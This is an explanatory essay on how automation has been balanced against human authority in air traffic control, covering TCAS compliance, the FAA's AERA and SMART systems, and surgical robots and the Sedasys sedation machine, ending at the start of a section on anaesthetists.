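In *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs*, Michalski and Drozdowski (2022) used radar recordings from the busiest part of European airspace to check what aircraft did after a TCAS advisory. The data covered nine million flight hours, according to *What's Going On Up There?*, their summary for controllers and pilots. Crews followed only 38% of the advisories, and in 58% of cases they either did not follow them or flew in the opposite direction. IFATCA puts the share flown in the opposite direction at 34% and calls the trend "alarming".

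Results were much better 12 seconds after the advisory, but pilots still did not fly almost a third of advisories correctly. Some of the early failures may therefore be slow responses, such as when a crew needs a few seconds to stop a climb. Radar can't show whether a pilot misunderstood the advisory, trusted the view from the window or decided that the alert was a nuisance. But the design allows five seconds for a first response, so a pilot who reacts late loses some of the protection even if they intend to comply.

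Since the collision, other pilots have followed a controller's instruction over a conflicting advisory, as the Tupolev crew did. Learmount, in *Eurocontrol forced to reissue guidance on correct responses to anti-collision alerts*, describes a 767 whose crew were told by a controller to climb just before an advisory told them to descend. They climbed, and so did an A319 following its own advisory. The two aircraft passed 400 feet apart vertically and half a kilometre apart horizontally. In another case, an A319 pilot misread an advisory to "adjust vertical speed", which always meant slowing the climb or descent, and climbed faster. That aircraft passed another at the same height, 2.4 kilometres away.

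Pilots have thus accepted the rule, but they don't always follow it. EUROCONTROL lists pilots' failure to follow advisories among Europe's top five operational safety hazards, according to *Pilot TCAS RA compliance tool*. IATA, the airlines' trade association, planned to add measures of compliance to its flight-data service in 2025 so that airlines could monitor their crews.

The Airbus A380 and A350 can fly the advisory automatically, partly because Airbus worried that pilots would react too slowly or incorrectly, according to 50SkyShades' *Risks from in flight pilot error persist*. The captain of the Boeing at Überlingen had to switch the autopilot off before following the advisory, whereas on these newer aircraft the autopilot makes the climb or descent and the pilot can intervene only by disconnecting it.

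## Why do controllers still separate aircraft themselves?

A collision avoidance system issues instructions only when two aircraft are already dangerously close. For the rest of the flight, controllers keep aircraft apart. Computers now warn them of conflicts and let them test a solution before using it, but the controller still chooses the instruction and gives it to the pilot. In the 1980s the United States planned to hand that choice to computers. The programme ended in 1994, before anyone had tried the idea on real traffic, more because of cost than any objection from controllers.

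A controller handling long-distance flights looks after a sector, one block of airspace. In American high-altitude airspace, controllers must normally keep aircraft at least five nautical miles apart horizontally or 1,000 feet apart vertically. The controller watches the radar, predicts which aircraft will come too close, and tells pilots to change height, heading or speed. Fifteen aircraft form 105 pairs that could conflict, and thirty form 435. Most pairs are never near each other, but the work still grows faster than the traffic, so a sector can hold only as many aircraft as its controller can follow, a limit that automation was supposed to remove.

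### The plan for a computer controller

The FAA began its plan to modernise air traffic control in 1981. Its centrepiece was the Advanced Automation System (AAS), a set of new computers and displays for control centres. Software called Automated En Route Air Traffic Control (AERA) would then run on the new machines. MITRE, a non-profit organisation that does research for the government, developed AERA in three phases:

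- AERA 1 would predict each aircraft's path across several sectors and warn of conflicts.
- AERA 2 would also work out solutions and suggest them to the controller.
- AERA 3 would choose the solutions and carry them out, with people supervising.

On the ten-level scale of automation, AERA 2 would have reached level 3, where the computer offers a few options, or level 4, where it offers just one. AERA 3 would have reached level 7 or above, where the computer acts first. Under the 1985 version of the plan, AERA 1 would begin operating in 1993 and the other two phases would follow by 2000.

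The fullest inside account is *AERA 3 and the NAS Plan* (Nelson, 2024), a memoir by an analyst who worked at MITRE on the programme's costs and later on AERA 3. Nelson estimates that about 150 people were developing AERA around 1990. One of them, William Niedringhaus, used linear programming, a mathematical method for finding the best solution within fixed limits. The limits were flat surfaces in the airspace that an aircraft could not cross without coming too close to another. The computer had to find an efficient path through the remaining space.

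Nelson thought that the fastest and most local decisions should be automated and that people should supervise from a level above, because a human who stepped in aircraft by aircraft would be too slow. The link between each sector and the national traffic planners would also have to be automated, since the sector would no longer have a controller for them to talk to. MITRE never built a prototype detailed enough to test these ideas. Even Nelson, who regrets that AERA 3 was cancelled, calls it "a good lead for research but not an operational system".

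### Did the 1981 strike lead to AERA?

On 3 August 1981 about 13,000 American controllers went on strike over pay and working hours. The law forbade federal employees to strike, and President Reagan dismissed more than 11,000 of the strikers. Their union, PATCO, lost the right to represent controllers. The FAA kept aircraft flying with supervisors, military controllers and the staff who had stayed at work, but it had to cut the number of flights.

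Engineers had the idea for AERA 3 before the strike. A colleague showed Nelson a 1973 report that anticipated it, and in November 1981 Robert Wesson and colleagues at the research organisation RAND published a long critique of AERA, too soon for the concept to have been a response to the strike. They preferred a design in which controllers stayed in charge and called on automated helpers as needed. Domogala, in *Back To The Future*, an article for the international controllers' federation IFATCA, presents AERA 3 as a consequence of the strike, and says the government saw a chance to replace "pesky and disruptive controllers" with computers. The strike must have made automation more attractive to an agency that had just lost most of its workforce.

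Nelson links the strike to a different change, the growth of traffic flow management into a separate job. With so few controllers left, somebody had to limit how many aircraft reached each sector. A flow manager may hold a flight at its departure airport or send it around a storm, and the controller separates whatever traffic then arrives. Automation has developed differently in the two jobs ever since.

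### Why the programme ended

By 1994 the estimated cost of the AAS had roughly tripled, to more than $7 billion, and the system was years late. The FAA had asked for computers that would be out of service for only about three seconds a year. It also kept revising its requirements, including how screens would replace the paper strips that controllers used to track each flight. Under pressure from Congress over the cost, the agency cancelled most of the AAS, including the computers AERA was meant to run on, and kept a smaller project to replace controllers' displays.

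This was a failure of the computer platform. It is poor evidence about whether software could have separated aircraft, because that part of the design never got far enough to show whether it would work.

Nelson's team had found a weakness in the financial case years earlier. The FAA had promised that the plan would reduce its own costs, and the team concluded that it would not:

- Each controller's position would have more screens and processors, so maintenance would cost more.
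- The FAA wanted to merge about 180 terminal control facilities, which handle traffic near airports, into roughly 23 large centres. But controllers' pay depended on how busy their facility was, so the remaining staff would each cost more.
- Savings on staff and maintenance would at best balance out, leaving nothing to pay for the new equipment.

Airlines and their passengers stood to gain much more, because AERA would let aircraft fly closer to their ideal routes. The team calculated that these benefits would comfortably exceed the whole cost, even with overruns. But the FAA would have to pay for these benefits to others from its own budget. Nelson blames the cancellation on a Congress that looked only at the budget and on managers who had ignored the risk of overruns. In 1987 the team had forecast a cost well above the FAA's own figure, and Nelson remembers that the official estimate in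 1994 came very close to the team's forecast.

Many of Nelson's colleagues blamed the programme's "big bang" design, which they said tried to change too much at once. Nelson disagrees, but admits that the people involved never reached a consensus. Nelson was on the team that produced the favourable calculation, and so has a reason to defend it. The airlines' gains also depended on unfinished software.

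Liability probably mattered less. American courts had held the government liable for controllers' negligence since the 1950s, so it already paid when separation failed. AERA 3 would have raised the harder question of whether to blame a supervisor who had no time to notice the computer's mistake, but the programme ended before anyone had to answer it.

Controllers had reason to oppose AERA 3, which would have ended their main task. But they had no union between 1981 and 1987, when the National Air Traffic Controllers Association (NATCA) won the right to represent them. MITRE also brought a team of controllers into each phase of the work. Nelson reports "some success" in persuading them that they would be better off supervising than making tense decisions from minute to minute. Nelson promoted the idea and may remember its reception too kindly, and a small team could not speak for all controllers.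 Still, neither Nelson nor Domogala describes controllers stopping the programme.

### How the controllers' federation retold the story

Domogala's article consists largely of extracts from Nelson's memoir, so it doesn't independently confirm what Nelson says. It quotes his finding that the plan would not save the FAA money, but omits his finding that the benefits to airspace users would outweigh the costs. A reader of the article would therefore conclude that automation was not economically worthwhile, although Nelson found that it was.

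A quotation from Nelson had also changed by the time Domogala used it. Nelson wrote that keeping some large terminal facilities as a backup was "an option I favored". In Domogala's version, still in quotation marks, there was "a need" for these backups and "actual controllers" would staff them. The change turns a preference about buildings into an admission that the computers still needed people.

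Both writers regret that nobody settled what people should do in a highly automated system. Domogala treats this as a warning about current European plans to let computers first suggest solutions and later resolve conflicts themselves. The article points out that jamming and false signals now disrupt aircraft's satellite navigation, and that controllers kept as a backup need to maintain their skills. Nelson wanted the research to continue so that more automation could follow. The federation's point about backup is sound, but the history of AERA does not prove it.

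### The tools that controllers accepted

The part of AERA that survived was a conflict probe, which is software that looks for future conflicts between flight plans. It was the only AERA function that Nelson knew to be in use by 2011. MITRE developed it into the User Request Evaluation Tool, which controllers in Indianapolis and Memphis tried out in the 1990s and the FAA installed across the country in the following decade. It works in this order:

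1. The software combines each aircraft's flight plan, radar track and performance with the forecast wind, and predicts its path.
2. It compares the predicted paths and warns the controller of possible conflicts up to about 20 minutes ahead.
3. The controller can enter a trial change, such as a new height or route, and see whether it would solve the problem or cause another.
4. The controller decides whether to use the change and tells the pilot.

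Two jets flying towards each other at 480 knots are 320 nautical miles apart 20 minutes before they meet. If the forecast wind along one jet's path is wrong by 10 knots, its predicted position after those 20 minutes will be off by more than three miles, over half the five-mile minimum separation. Some early warnings will therefore concern aircraft that would have passed safely, and others will come late. A controller can wait, check again and act once the prediction is more certain, whereas a computer that acted on every early warning would move many aircraft unnecessarily.

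The probe takes over much of the gathering and analysis of information, but the controller still decides what to do. Since 2011, British controllers have had a similar tool that looks 18 minutes ahead.

Controllers were less fond of an earlier function that detected conflicts they had not corrected. They nicknamed it the "snitch patch". A timely warning helps controllers, but managers can also use a record of missed conflicts to discipline them.

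### How far should automation go?

The National Research Council's 1998 panel recommended a limit on automation close to the one controllers had accepted in practice. It favoured high levels of automation for gathering and presenting information, but said that for decisions with more than a little uncertainty or risk, the computer should at most suggest a preferred action (level 4). That limit would have allowed AERA 2 but ruled out AERA 3.

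The panel left room for designers to go further with automation if they could keep controllers from losing vigilance, awareness of the traffic, skills and teamwork. Designers would also have to show how people could recover if the automation failed.

Recovery is the hardest condition to meet. If automation lets a sector hold twice as many aircraft, they will be closer together, and the controller will have less time to prevent a collision if the automation fails. The controller will also need longer to understand the situation, because the automation has been choosing the instructions. As the automation performs better in normal use, managers will want to send more traffic through the sector, which would make a takeover harder and leave the controller with only nominal authority.

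Experiments support part of this argument. In *Automation in Future Air Traffic Management* (2005), Ulla Metzger and Raja Parasuraman gave experienced controllers in a simulator an aid that detected conflicts. When the aid was reliable, controllers performed better and had a lower mental workload. When it missed a conflict, they were less likely to notice it than when they worked without the aid. The aid only gave warnings, which is well within the panel's limit, so keeping automation to that limit does not remove the problem.

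NASA researchers tested a design much closer to AERA 3. *Toward Automated Air Traffic Control* (2012), by Thomas Prevot and colleagues, describes simulations in which software found and resolved routine conflicts and sent the new routes directly to the aircraft. Controllers handled the exceptions, such as conflicts the software could not solve within its limits, and could oversee much more traffic than they could have separated by hand. This is good evidence for the extra capacity that AERA's designers had hoped for, but handling that much traffic also creates the recovery problem, since nobody could separate it manually after a complete failure.

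Controllers may also refuse good advice. In *Strategic Conformance* (2016), Carl Westin, Clark Borst and Brian Hilburn tested whether controllers would accept advice more readily if it matched their own way of working. Sixteen controllers first solved a series of conflicts in a simulator. Later they faced the same conflicts, disguised so they would not recognise them, along with advice that seemed to come from a computer. The advice was either the controller's own earlier solution or a different one that a colleague had used.

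Controllers accepted their own disguised solutions more often, agreed with them more strongly and responded to them faster, but still rejected them about a quarter of the time. An unfamiliar style cannot explain those refusals. Some controllers may have changed their minds about a problem with several good answers, and others may have distrusted anything that a machine proposed. Either way, a refusal does not show that the advice was bad, and controllers will still reject some advice that is tailored to them. A computer that copies a controller's habits will also copy the poor ones.

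### What controllers did that the equipment did not

The sociologist Diane Vaughan watched controllers at work in 2000 and 2001 at four facilities in New England: a high-altitude centre, a terminal control facility and two airport towers. She returned in 2017. In *Dead Reckoning* (2021), she describes a skill that resembles the navigator's method of that name. To predict where aircraft will be, controllers use the radar and the rules, but also their experience of how different aircraft climb and how different crews respond. They may notice from a pilot's hesitant voice that an instruction has not got through. They listen to the colleagues beside them and prepare for traffic before anyone formally hands it over.

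New equipment could disturb this work even when it functioned as designed. A controller who wrote on a paper strip or pushed it out of line left a reminder that colleagues could also see. A screen that replaced the strip held the same flight data but did not automatically provide the reminder. Controllers made up for such losses themselves with new habits, improvised reminders and extra checks on one another. These workarounds kept traffic safe, but they could also hide the equipment's design faults from the managers who had bought it.

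Vaughan's research also covers 11 September 2001, when controllers across the country landed about 4,500 aircraft after the hijackings. They had no rehearsed procedure for clearing the airspace, so software that relied on rules written in advance would have had few that applied.

Most of these observations are about 25 years old and predate the spread of conflict probes across the country. Even the later visits came well before the AI systems of 2026. The observations show what people contributed alongside the equipment of that time. A current system might recognise hesitation in a voice or learn how each airline's aircraft climb. It would still need approval for a task in which very rare mistakes can kill hundreds of people, and the recovery problem would remain even if the system seldom failed.

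### SMART

The FAA's latest automation, Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes and Trajectories (SMART), is for flow management, the job that grew out of the strike. It uses AI to predict where traffic will exceed the capacity of airports or airspace, so that planners can change routes and departure times before aircraft take off. FAA's *Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes, and Trajectories (SMART)* calls it a "planning layer" and leaves controllers responsible for separation. The agency awarded Air Space Intelligence a 12-year, $875 million contract in June 2026.

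The FAA started using SMART around Washington, D.C., on 21 September and extended it to all 22 of its high-altitude control centres in November. Ryan (2026), in *FAA Expands AI-Assisted Traffic Management Nationwide*, traces how a recommendation travels:

1. SMART combines about 200 streams of data, including weather, flight paths, traffic and the number of controllers on duty, and identifies likely congestion.
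2. FAA specialists in Washington study the results and forward recommendations on scheduling to the agency's national command centre in Warrenton, Virginia.
3. The command centre sends them to the facilities concerned.
4. Local managers decide whether to adopt them.
5. Controllers separate the aircraft that arrive.

SMART is a long way from AERA 3, because people can stop its recommendations at three points before they affect a flight. The FAA promises that SMART cannot replace controllers or take control of an aircraft, and that local leaders may "accept or pass on" its suggestions, according to General Aviation News' *FAA Launches New AI Air Traffic Control Tool* (2026). Shepardson's *Lawmakers ask FAA to pause use of new AI tool* (2026) reports that Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy called SMART essentially "dumb AI" and said that controllers would always control the airspace.

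However, a manager has the final say over a recommendation, and the controller who handles the traffic may have no part in the decision. Controllers have worked with other people's flow decisions for decades, but the number of aircraft in a sector affects how well a controller can separate them. Controllers will have more time for each decision if SMART spreads traffic more evenly, and less if it wrongly predicts that a sector can take more aircraft, even though their formal authority stays the same.

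#### The evidence so far

The FAA credits SMART with helping to reroute 180 flights between its launch and 10 November, saving each an average of 10 minutes and nearly 80 gallons of fuel, or 30 hours and about 14,000 gallons in total. The 180 flights amount to fewer than four a day, in a region whose three main airports handle well over a thousand. It is unclear from these figures how many recommendations managers turned down, or whether planners would have rerouted some of these flights anyway. The figures measure efficiency and provide little evidence about safety.

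Representative Don Beyer of Virginia, an early sceptic, said on 2 October that talking with the FAA's administrator had eased some worries (Graham 2026, *Transportation works to ease fears about new AI air traffic control tool*). A week later he joined more than two dozen lawmakers in asking the agency to pause the system. In their letter, published by Ocasio-Cortez's office (2026), they wrote that several sources had told them frontline safety staff learned of the launch only days ahead or not at all.

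In their letter, the lawmakers asked how much weight controllers and flow specialists should give to a SMART recommendation, whether they can override it after their own managers have accepted it, and whether anyone records the override. The lawmakers also cited research showing that people rely too heavily on automated advice, especially when overworked. A log of accepted and rejected recommendations would help show whether people are really reviewing them, although Westin's experiment suggests that not every rejection reflects careful judgement.

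The lawmakers understood that a 90-day evaluation would come before any national expansion. The FAA expanded SMART after 50 days, and its announcement did not answer their questions about testing and training. On 24 November, 24 House Democrats wrote again to ask for proof that the agency had validated the system. They also raised reports of possible retaliation against employees who had questioned the pace of the rollout (Ryan, 2026, *Lawmakers Question FAA's Nationwide AI Rollout*). The reports of late notice and retaliation are second-hand. The November letter's signatories all belong to the opposition party, but their request for test results is still reasonable.

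#### The union's position

NATCA has supported modernisation but insisted on taking part in it. In March 2025 its president, Nick Daniels, told Congress that the system was 3,600 controllers short and asked that the union be included in work on staffing and new technology (NATCA, 2025). In July 2026 the union joined an industry coalition that promotes modernisation, and Daniels said that the people who operate the system "must have a seat at the table" (NATCA, 2026).

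Daniels, the union president, had welcomed the idea behind SMART in April. "Humans will separate airplanes," Daniels said, in remarks quoted in AVweb's *FAA SMART Airspace Tool Could Demo In September*, adding that controllers had lacked a system to help manage the airspace "before the day even begins". The union accepts a machine that plans traffic but wants its members to keep separating aircraft, and endorsing the planning tool may make that role easier to defend.

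The union's complaint that the FAA excluded it concerns the writing of a new workforce plan, which sharply lowered the target number of fully qualified controllers, according to FLYING's *ATCs Left Out of FAA Staffing Model Change, Union Says*. The union also disputes the research behind the new target. In their October letter, lawmakers asked whether the FAA had consulted the union about SMART. Staffing may affect controllers' effective authority more than SMART does, since at an understaffed facility each controller has more aircraft to watch and less time to question the computer's proposals.

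Three days after the national expansion, a telecommunications failure led the FAA to stop departures across the country. The agency ruled out SMART as a cause because the platform does not feed information directly into the air traffic control system. The lack of a direct link also limits the harm a bad recommendation could do. The recommendation would have to pass through the specialists, the command centre and a local manager, and would then reach the controller as a needless delay or as too many aircraft at once.

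## Why did operating rooms accept surgical robots but reject a sedation machine?

Surgeons have used the da Vinci, the best-known surgical robot, in millions of operations. Sedasys, a machine that sedated patients for colonoscopies, reached only a handful of American hospitals before Johnson & Johnson withdrew it in March 2016. Sedasys let gastroenterologists and nurses do work that had belonged to anaesthetists, and few hospitals stood to gain by buying it. These obstacles mattered more than how much the machine did on its own. The da Vinci moves only when a surgeon moves it, but surgeons also use robots that cut bone by themselves, and Sedasys left any increase in the dose to a clinician.

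### The surgeon as captain of the ship

To operate, a surgeon needs a state licence to practise medicine, a hospital's permission to work in its operating rooms, and the patient's consent to the particular procedure. In 1914 New York's highest court held in *Schloendorff v. Society of New York Hospital* that a surgeon who operates without consent commits an assault. Patients can refuse an operation, but once they are unconscious they depend on the surgeon's judgement.

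American courts later compared the surgeon to a ship's captain. In December 1943 an obstetrician in Philadelphia was delivering a baby by caesarean section when the mother began to bleed heavily. The obstetrician handed the baby to a hospital intern, who had to put into each eye a drop or two of silver nitrate, a caustic liquid that prevents infection. According to a nurse who was there, the intern squirted in far more and did not rinse it out. The child lost her right eye, and her family sued the obstetrician.

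The trial judge dismissed the case, but Pennsylvania's supreme court sent it back for a jury to decide. In the majority opinion in *McConnell v. Williams*, Stern (1949) reasoned that a surgeon is in "the same complete charge" of assistants during an operation as a captain is of everyone on board. The obstetrician had testified to complete control of the room. Stern held that the right to control the intern was enough to create liability, whether or not the obstetrician had used it. The obstetrician could therefore be liable even though a doctor fighting a haemorrhage could hardly have watched the intern's hands. A dissenting judge objected that the obstetrician had not hired the intern and could not dismiss them.

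The "captain of the ship" doctrine also gave injured patients someone to sue, because the law then protected charitable hospitals from such claims. In 1961 the court extended it to cover anaesthetists in *Rockwell v. Kaplan*, where the surgeon had conceded that an anaesthetist would have to stop if told to.

The doctrine weakened as hospitals became liable for their own staff. Most states abolished the protection for charities, and LSU Law's *Hospital Employees* explains that courts came to recognise nurses' independent authority over many tasks. Even during an operation, the hospital, not the surgeon, controls the sponge count. *Malpractice* (Pope, 1971) reports that by 1971 Pennsylvania's supreme court had ruled that a trial judge must let the jury decide whether a surgeon is liable for an assistant's negligence. Surgeons still conduct the operation, but other professions in the room make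 decisions of their own. Anaesthetists decide how deeply to sedate a patient and how to keep the patient breathing.

### A robot that follows the surgeon's hands

In a da Vinci operation, the surgeon sits at a console a few steps from the patient and looks through a viewer at a magnified, three-dimensional picture from a camera inside the body. The surgeon moves two hand controls, and a computer turns those movements into smaller, steadier ones by instruments that enter the body through short incisions. The instruments stop if the surgeon's head leaves the viewer. A colleague stands beside the patient to change instruments and deal with problems there.

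A surgeon using a robot still makes every decision, although what they know depends heavily on the camera. Since 2015 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, has preferred the term "robotically-assisted surgical devices" to stress that the surgeon has continuous control. More than 60,000 surgeons have performed over 12 million procedures with the da Vinci robot, according to *Rapid AI Integration in Surgery Raises Safety and Governance Concerns* (Jacobs, 2026). In early 2026 a surgeon in London used a robot to remove the prostate of a patient in Gibraltar, more than 1,000 miles away. That surgeon, like a ship's master ashore, could act only through a working data link, and Jacobs asks how such a team would handle a complication.

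The da Vinci harmed trainees more than it did their teachers. In *Shadow Learning*, Matthew Beane (2019) compared robotic and open surgery during two years of observation at five hospitals and interviewed people at 13 leading teaching hospitals. Open surgery needs several pairs of hands, so a trainee starts by holding tissue aside and gradually takes over more of the operation. With the da Vinci, the senior surgeon controls the camera and all the instruments alone, so trainees spent much of their time watching. The approved way of learning no longer worked.

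Only a minority of the trainees Beane studied became competent with the robot, and they did so by bending the rules. They specialised in robotics early at the expense of general training, practised on simulators and with videos, and sought out operations where they could struggle with little supervision. A surgeon's authority over the robot depends on skill, so a hospital can weaken the next generation's authority by training them poorly, even if it takes none away from today's surgeons.

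#### Why surgeons took it up

Evidence of better results does not fully explain the robot's spread. *Receipt of Industry Payments and Surgeons' Adoption of Robotic-Assisted Surgery* (Loh, Norton and colleagues, 2026) reports that robotic repairs of groin hernias have increased 40-fold in the United States, although a large randomised trial found that patients did about as well with ordinary keyhole surgery. The paper also cites research showing that patients having urological or gynaecological surgery were two to five times as likely to have a robotic operation where hospitals competed for patients.

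Loh and colleagues examined whether payments from Intuitive Surgical, which makes the da Vinci robot, were linked to how often surgeons used a robot. They followed 20,313 surgeons who performed four common types of abdominal operation on Medicare patients between 2011 and 2021. About 29% received a payment, which could be for training, travel or consulting.

| Surgeons | Robotic share before | Robotic share after |
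|---|---|---|
| Never paid (compared from a randomly assigned year) | 0.6% | 1.4% |
| Paid any amount | 0.8% | 11.6% |
| Paid $500 or less | 1.5% | 3.7% |
| Paid more than $10,000 | 0.4% | 17.0% |

Payment was associated with an extra rise of 9.9 percentage points. But most payments were connected with education, and surgeons have to train before they can use the robot. A hospital that buys a da Vinci will send its surgeons for training and then expect them to operate with it, which would produce the same pattern. The researchers did not know which hospitals owned a robot. The larger payments are harder to explain as the cost of initial training, though the company may also have hired its keenest users as consultants.

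Financial incentives favoured adopting the da Vinci, whatever effect the payments had. Surgeons kept their work and their fees, and hospitals could advertise a robot that often cost more than $1 million.

### A robot that milled bone

ROBODOC took over part of the cutting. Engineers at IBM and surgeons at the University of California, Davis, developed it for hip replacements, in which a surgeon fits the stem of an artificial joint into a cavity in the thigh bone. It first operated on a human patient in 1992. An operation went as follows:

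1. In early versions, the surgeon fixed metal pins in the patient's thigh bone and took a CT scan.
2. The surgeon used the scan to choose an implant and its exact position on a computer.
3. In the operating room, the surgeon exposed the bone, clamped it to the robot, and matched the real bone to the scan by locating the pins.
4. The robot milled the cavity to the planned shape while the surgeon watched with a stop button in reach.

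The robot followed the surgeon's plan, so it acted on the surgeon's authority. The surgeon could stop it, but would find it hard to judge its cuts by eye because they were made to a fraction of a millimetre.

German hospitals adopted ROBODOC enthusiastically from 1994. The cavities fitted the implants well, but some patients were left with a limp or nerve damage, and many sued. Matthias Honl and colleagues reported a trial with 154 patients in *Comparison of Robotic-Assisted and Manual Implantation of a Primary Total Hip Replacement* (2003). In 13 of 74 robotic operations, the system failed and the surgeon finished by hand. The robot made patients' legs more equal in length, but 18% of the other 61 robotic patients later dislocated the hip, compared with 4% of those who had the ordinary operation. Surgeons had to expose more of the bone to give the robot access, which could damage the muscles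 that hold the hip in place.

One patient's case reached Germany's Federal Court of Justice in 2006. The court held that doctors who use a new method must tell patients that it may carry unknown risks, so consent to the operation was not automatically informed consent to the robot. The patient still lost, because her injury was nerve damage, which is a known risk of any hip replacement, and the doctors had warned her about it.

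By then German hospitals had largely stopped using ROBODOC. The FDA cleared it for hip replacements in 2008, and its successor, the TSolution One, is still among the most autonomous surgical robots with American clearance. Professional interest doesn't explain everything, because surgeons using ROBODOC still planned the operations, earned their fees and could stop the robot. It ran into difficulties because too many patients did badly.

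### How autonomous are today's robots?

In 2017, Guang-Zhong Yang and colleagues proposed six levels of autonomy for medical robots. In *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots* (2024), Lee, Baker and colleagues used a closely related scale to classify the robots in FDA records from 2015 to 2023. They screened 37,981 records and found 49 robots.

| Level | Division of work | Robots | Example |
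|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Human does everything | Not counted | Surgery by hand |
| 1 | Human has continuous control | 42 | da Vinci |
| 2 | Human hands over specific tasks | 4 | AquaBeam, which removes prostate tissue with a water jet after the surgeon completes a map |
| 3 | Human selects a strategy and the robot carries it out | 3 | TSolution One |
| 4 | Robot makes decisions under human supervision | 0 | None |
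| 5 | Robot needs no supervision | 0 | None |

Of the other two robots at level 3, one takes prostate biopsies and the other harvests hair follicles for transplants. Lee and colleagues found clinical test data for only 19 of the 49 robots, though these included all three at level 3. Most of the 49 reached the market through a process that compares a new device with one already on sale. Lee and colleagues worry that a series of small changes could lead to a much more autonomous robot without a matching increase in evidence.

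Jacobs, by contrast, writes that robot-assisted surgery "has reached Level 4", but cites no example of a robot at that level. The column, on the American College of Surgeons website, carries a note that the views are the author's own. Gumbs, Croner and Couffinhal (2026), in *Surgery 4.0*, agree that most robots are at level 1, but give bone milling as an example of level 4 because the machine removes the tissue while the surgeon only supervises. Lee and colleagues put the same kind of robot at level 3.

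Level 3 fits Yang's definitions better, because a bone-milling robot carries out a plan the surgeon has approved, and at level 4 it would have to make decisions during the operation. On that reading, none of the surgical robots the FDA had cleared by December 2023 was at level 4. Gumbs and colleagues also place eye lasers at level 4, but these are not among the more autonomous robots in the review.

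Gumbs and colleagues go further and describe the heart pacemaker as a level 5 device "in all but name", because it senses, decides and acts for years with no clinician involved. Nobody could pace a heart by hand for years, so the pacemaker took no work from any profession. That may be one reason its autonomy caused so little dispute.

### The gallbladder experiment

The system closest to level 4 so far is the experimental SRT-H. In *SRT-H*, Ji Woong Kim and colleagues (2025) tested it on eight gallbladders from dead pigs, using da Vinci instruments. The system performed one phase of gallbladder removal, clipping and cutting the duct and the artery that connect the organ to the body. The researchers divided this phase into 17 steps.

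SRT-H learned by imitating about 17 hours of recorded demonstrations on pig organs, which included some 16,000 separate movements. One part of the software generates a short instruction in ordinary language from the camera images, such as to place the next clip, and another part turns it into movements. If a movement goes wrong, the first part can generate a correction, such as to move an arm slightly to one side.

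The system finished all 17 steps on all eight organs without a human taking over the controls. It took a little over five minutes per organ, longer than a human surgeon, and corrected itself about six times per organ. Eight successes in a row on such varied tissue are impressive, but the true failure rate could still be as high as 31%, at 95% confidence. The organs did not bleed or move with breathing, and the system did not cut the gallbladder away from the liver.

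Jacobs writes that robots have performed gallbladder removals autonomously, but doesn't mention pigs. If that refers to SRT-H, it overstates the result. As of January 2026, *Artificial Intelligence in Oncologic Thoracic Surgery*, a review of AI in chest cancer surgery, reported no clinical investigations of autonomous surgical AI on human patients.

The surgeons don't call for a ban in either article. Jacobs wants standards like aviation's, and wants patients told clearly who or what is operating and who is accountable. Gumbs and colleagues belong to a French initiative to name and evaluate every device's level of autonomy, with the surgeon keeping "final clinical authority at every step". Neither article explains how a surgeon would keep effective authority over a robot that makes its own decisions in seconds.

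Lee and colleagues doubt that giving the surgeon the final decision will be enough for such robots. They also raise a licensing problem, because the FDA regulates devices while the medical profession largely regulates the practice of medicine, and a robot that chooses its own course in an operation might count as practising medicine.

### Sedasys

Patients having a colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a flexible camera, often want sedation. A nurse can give midazolam and fentanyl on the doctor's orders, but these drugs leave patients drowsy for hours. Propofol takes effect and wears off faster. Too much can stop a patient's breathing, and its American label limits its use to people trained in general anaesthesia. In practice that means an anaesthetist, either a specialist doctor or a specially trained nurse. The label therefore provided part of the profession's license,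 in Hughes's sense.

Johnson & Johnson began work on Sedasys in 2000 so that a gastroenterologist's team could give propofol without an anaesthetist in the room. FDA's *Summary of Safety and Effectiveness Data* (2013) describes how it worked:

1. The doctor chose a dose rate. The machine calculated a starting dose from the patient's weight and delivered it over three minutes.
2. Sensors measured the patient's oxygen, breathing, heart rate and blood pressure. A sound or vibration also prompted the patient to squeeze a handset, and a slow response suggested that the sedation was getting too deep.
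3. If oxygen or breathing began to fall, the machine paused the drug and later resumed at a lower rate. If the problem became serious, it stopped the drug until a clinician restarted it.
4. A clinician could raise the rate or give a small extra dose, but the machine limited how much and how often.

Sedasys took over much of the monitoring and could reduce or stop the drug on its own, but only a person could decide to increase the dose. It was less autonomous than ROBODOC in that important respect, and its errors would usually leave the patient too awake.

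The sedation machine was also very cautious. A reporter watching it at a hospital in Toledo, Ohio, heard a nurse repeatedly tell a sleepy patient to breathe deeply because the machine had reacted to a slightly low oxygen reading (Americus Times-Recorder, *Sedation device could replace doctors*, 2015).

#### The trial and the refusal

The company tested Sedasys on 1,000 patients, giving half the machine and half the usual midazolam-type sedation. Among colonoscopy patients, 5% of those on Sedasys had a significant drop in oxygen, compared with 15% of the others. The Sedasys patients also recovered faster, in 2.7 minutes on average instead of 6.3. But 12 Sedasys patients became more deeply sedated than intended, compared with five of the others. With so few cases the difference could be chance, but oversedation was the danger that worried anaesthetists most.

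In May 2009 a panel of outside experts voted 8–2 to recommend approval with conditions. All ten members wanted one person in the room whose only job was to watch the sedation and the patient's breathing. The FDA still refused approval in 2010. It asked for more data with anaesthetists in the comparison group, and the company replied that the agency had never suggested this before, according to *Johnson & Johnson and FDA Clash Over Rejection of Sedative* in Becker's ASC.

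The FDA had noted that the trial compared Sedasys with a nurse giving older drugs, but not with the anaesthetist it might replace. The agency also doubted that a short course could prepare gastroenterologists and nurses to rescue a patient who had stopped breathing, and nobody had tested whether such a course worked.

The company appealed, then dropped the appeal in December 2011 when the FDA agreed to look again, as FDAnews' *Ethicon Drops Sedasys PMA Appeal As FDA Agrees to “Expeditious” Review* (2011) reports. Ethicon was the Johnson & Johnson subsidiary behind the machine. Approval came in May 2013 with tight restrictions:

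- Doctors could use Sedasys only for colonoscopies and examinations of the upper digestive tract, in adults who were healthy or had mild illness.
- It could provide only minimal to moderate sedation, in which the patient still responds.
- The person managing the sedation needed special training and could have no other job during the procedure.
- An anaesthesia professional had to be on site and immediately available.

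The company could try to get the last restriction removed with two further studies. One would follow 866 patients to see whether staff responded to every alarm, and a single confirmed failure would keep the restriction in place. The other would follow 7,430 patients and count how often an anaesthetist had to rescue someone. Ethicon's *Sedasys Post Approval Study Users Response to System Alarms* shows that the alarm study ended early with 51 patients.

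#### The anaesthetists' campaign

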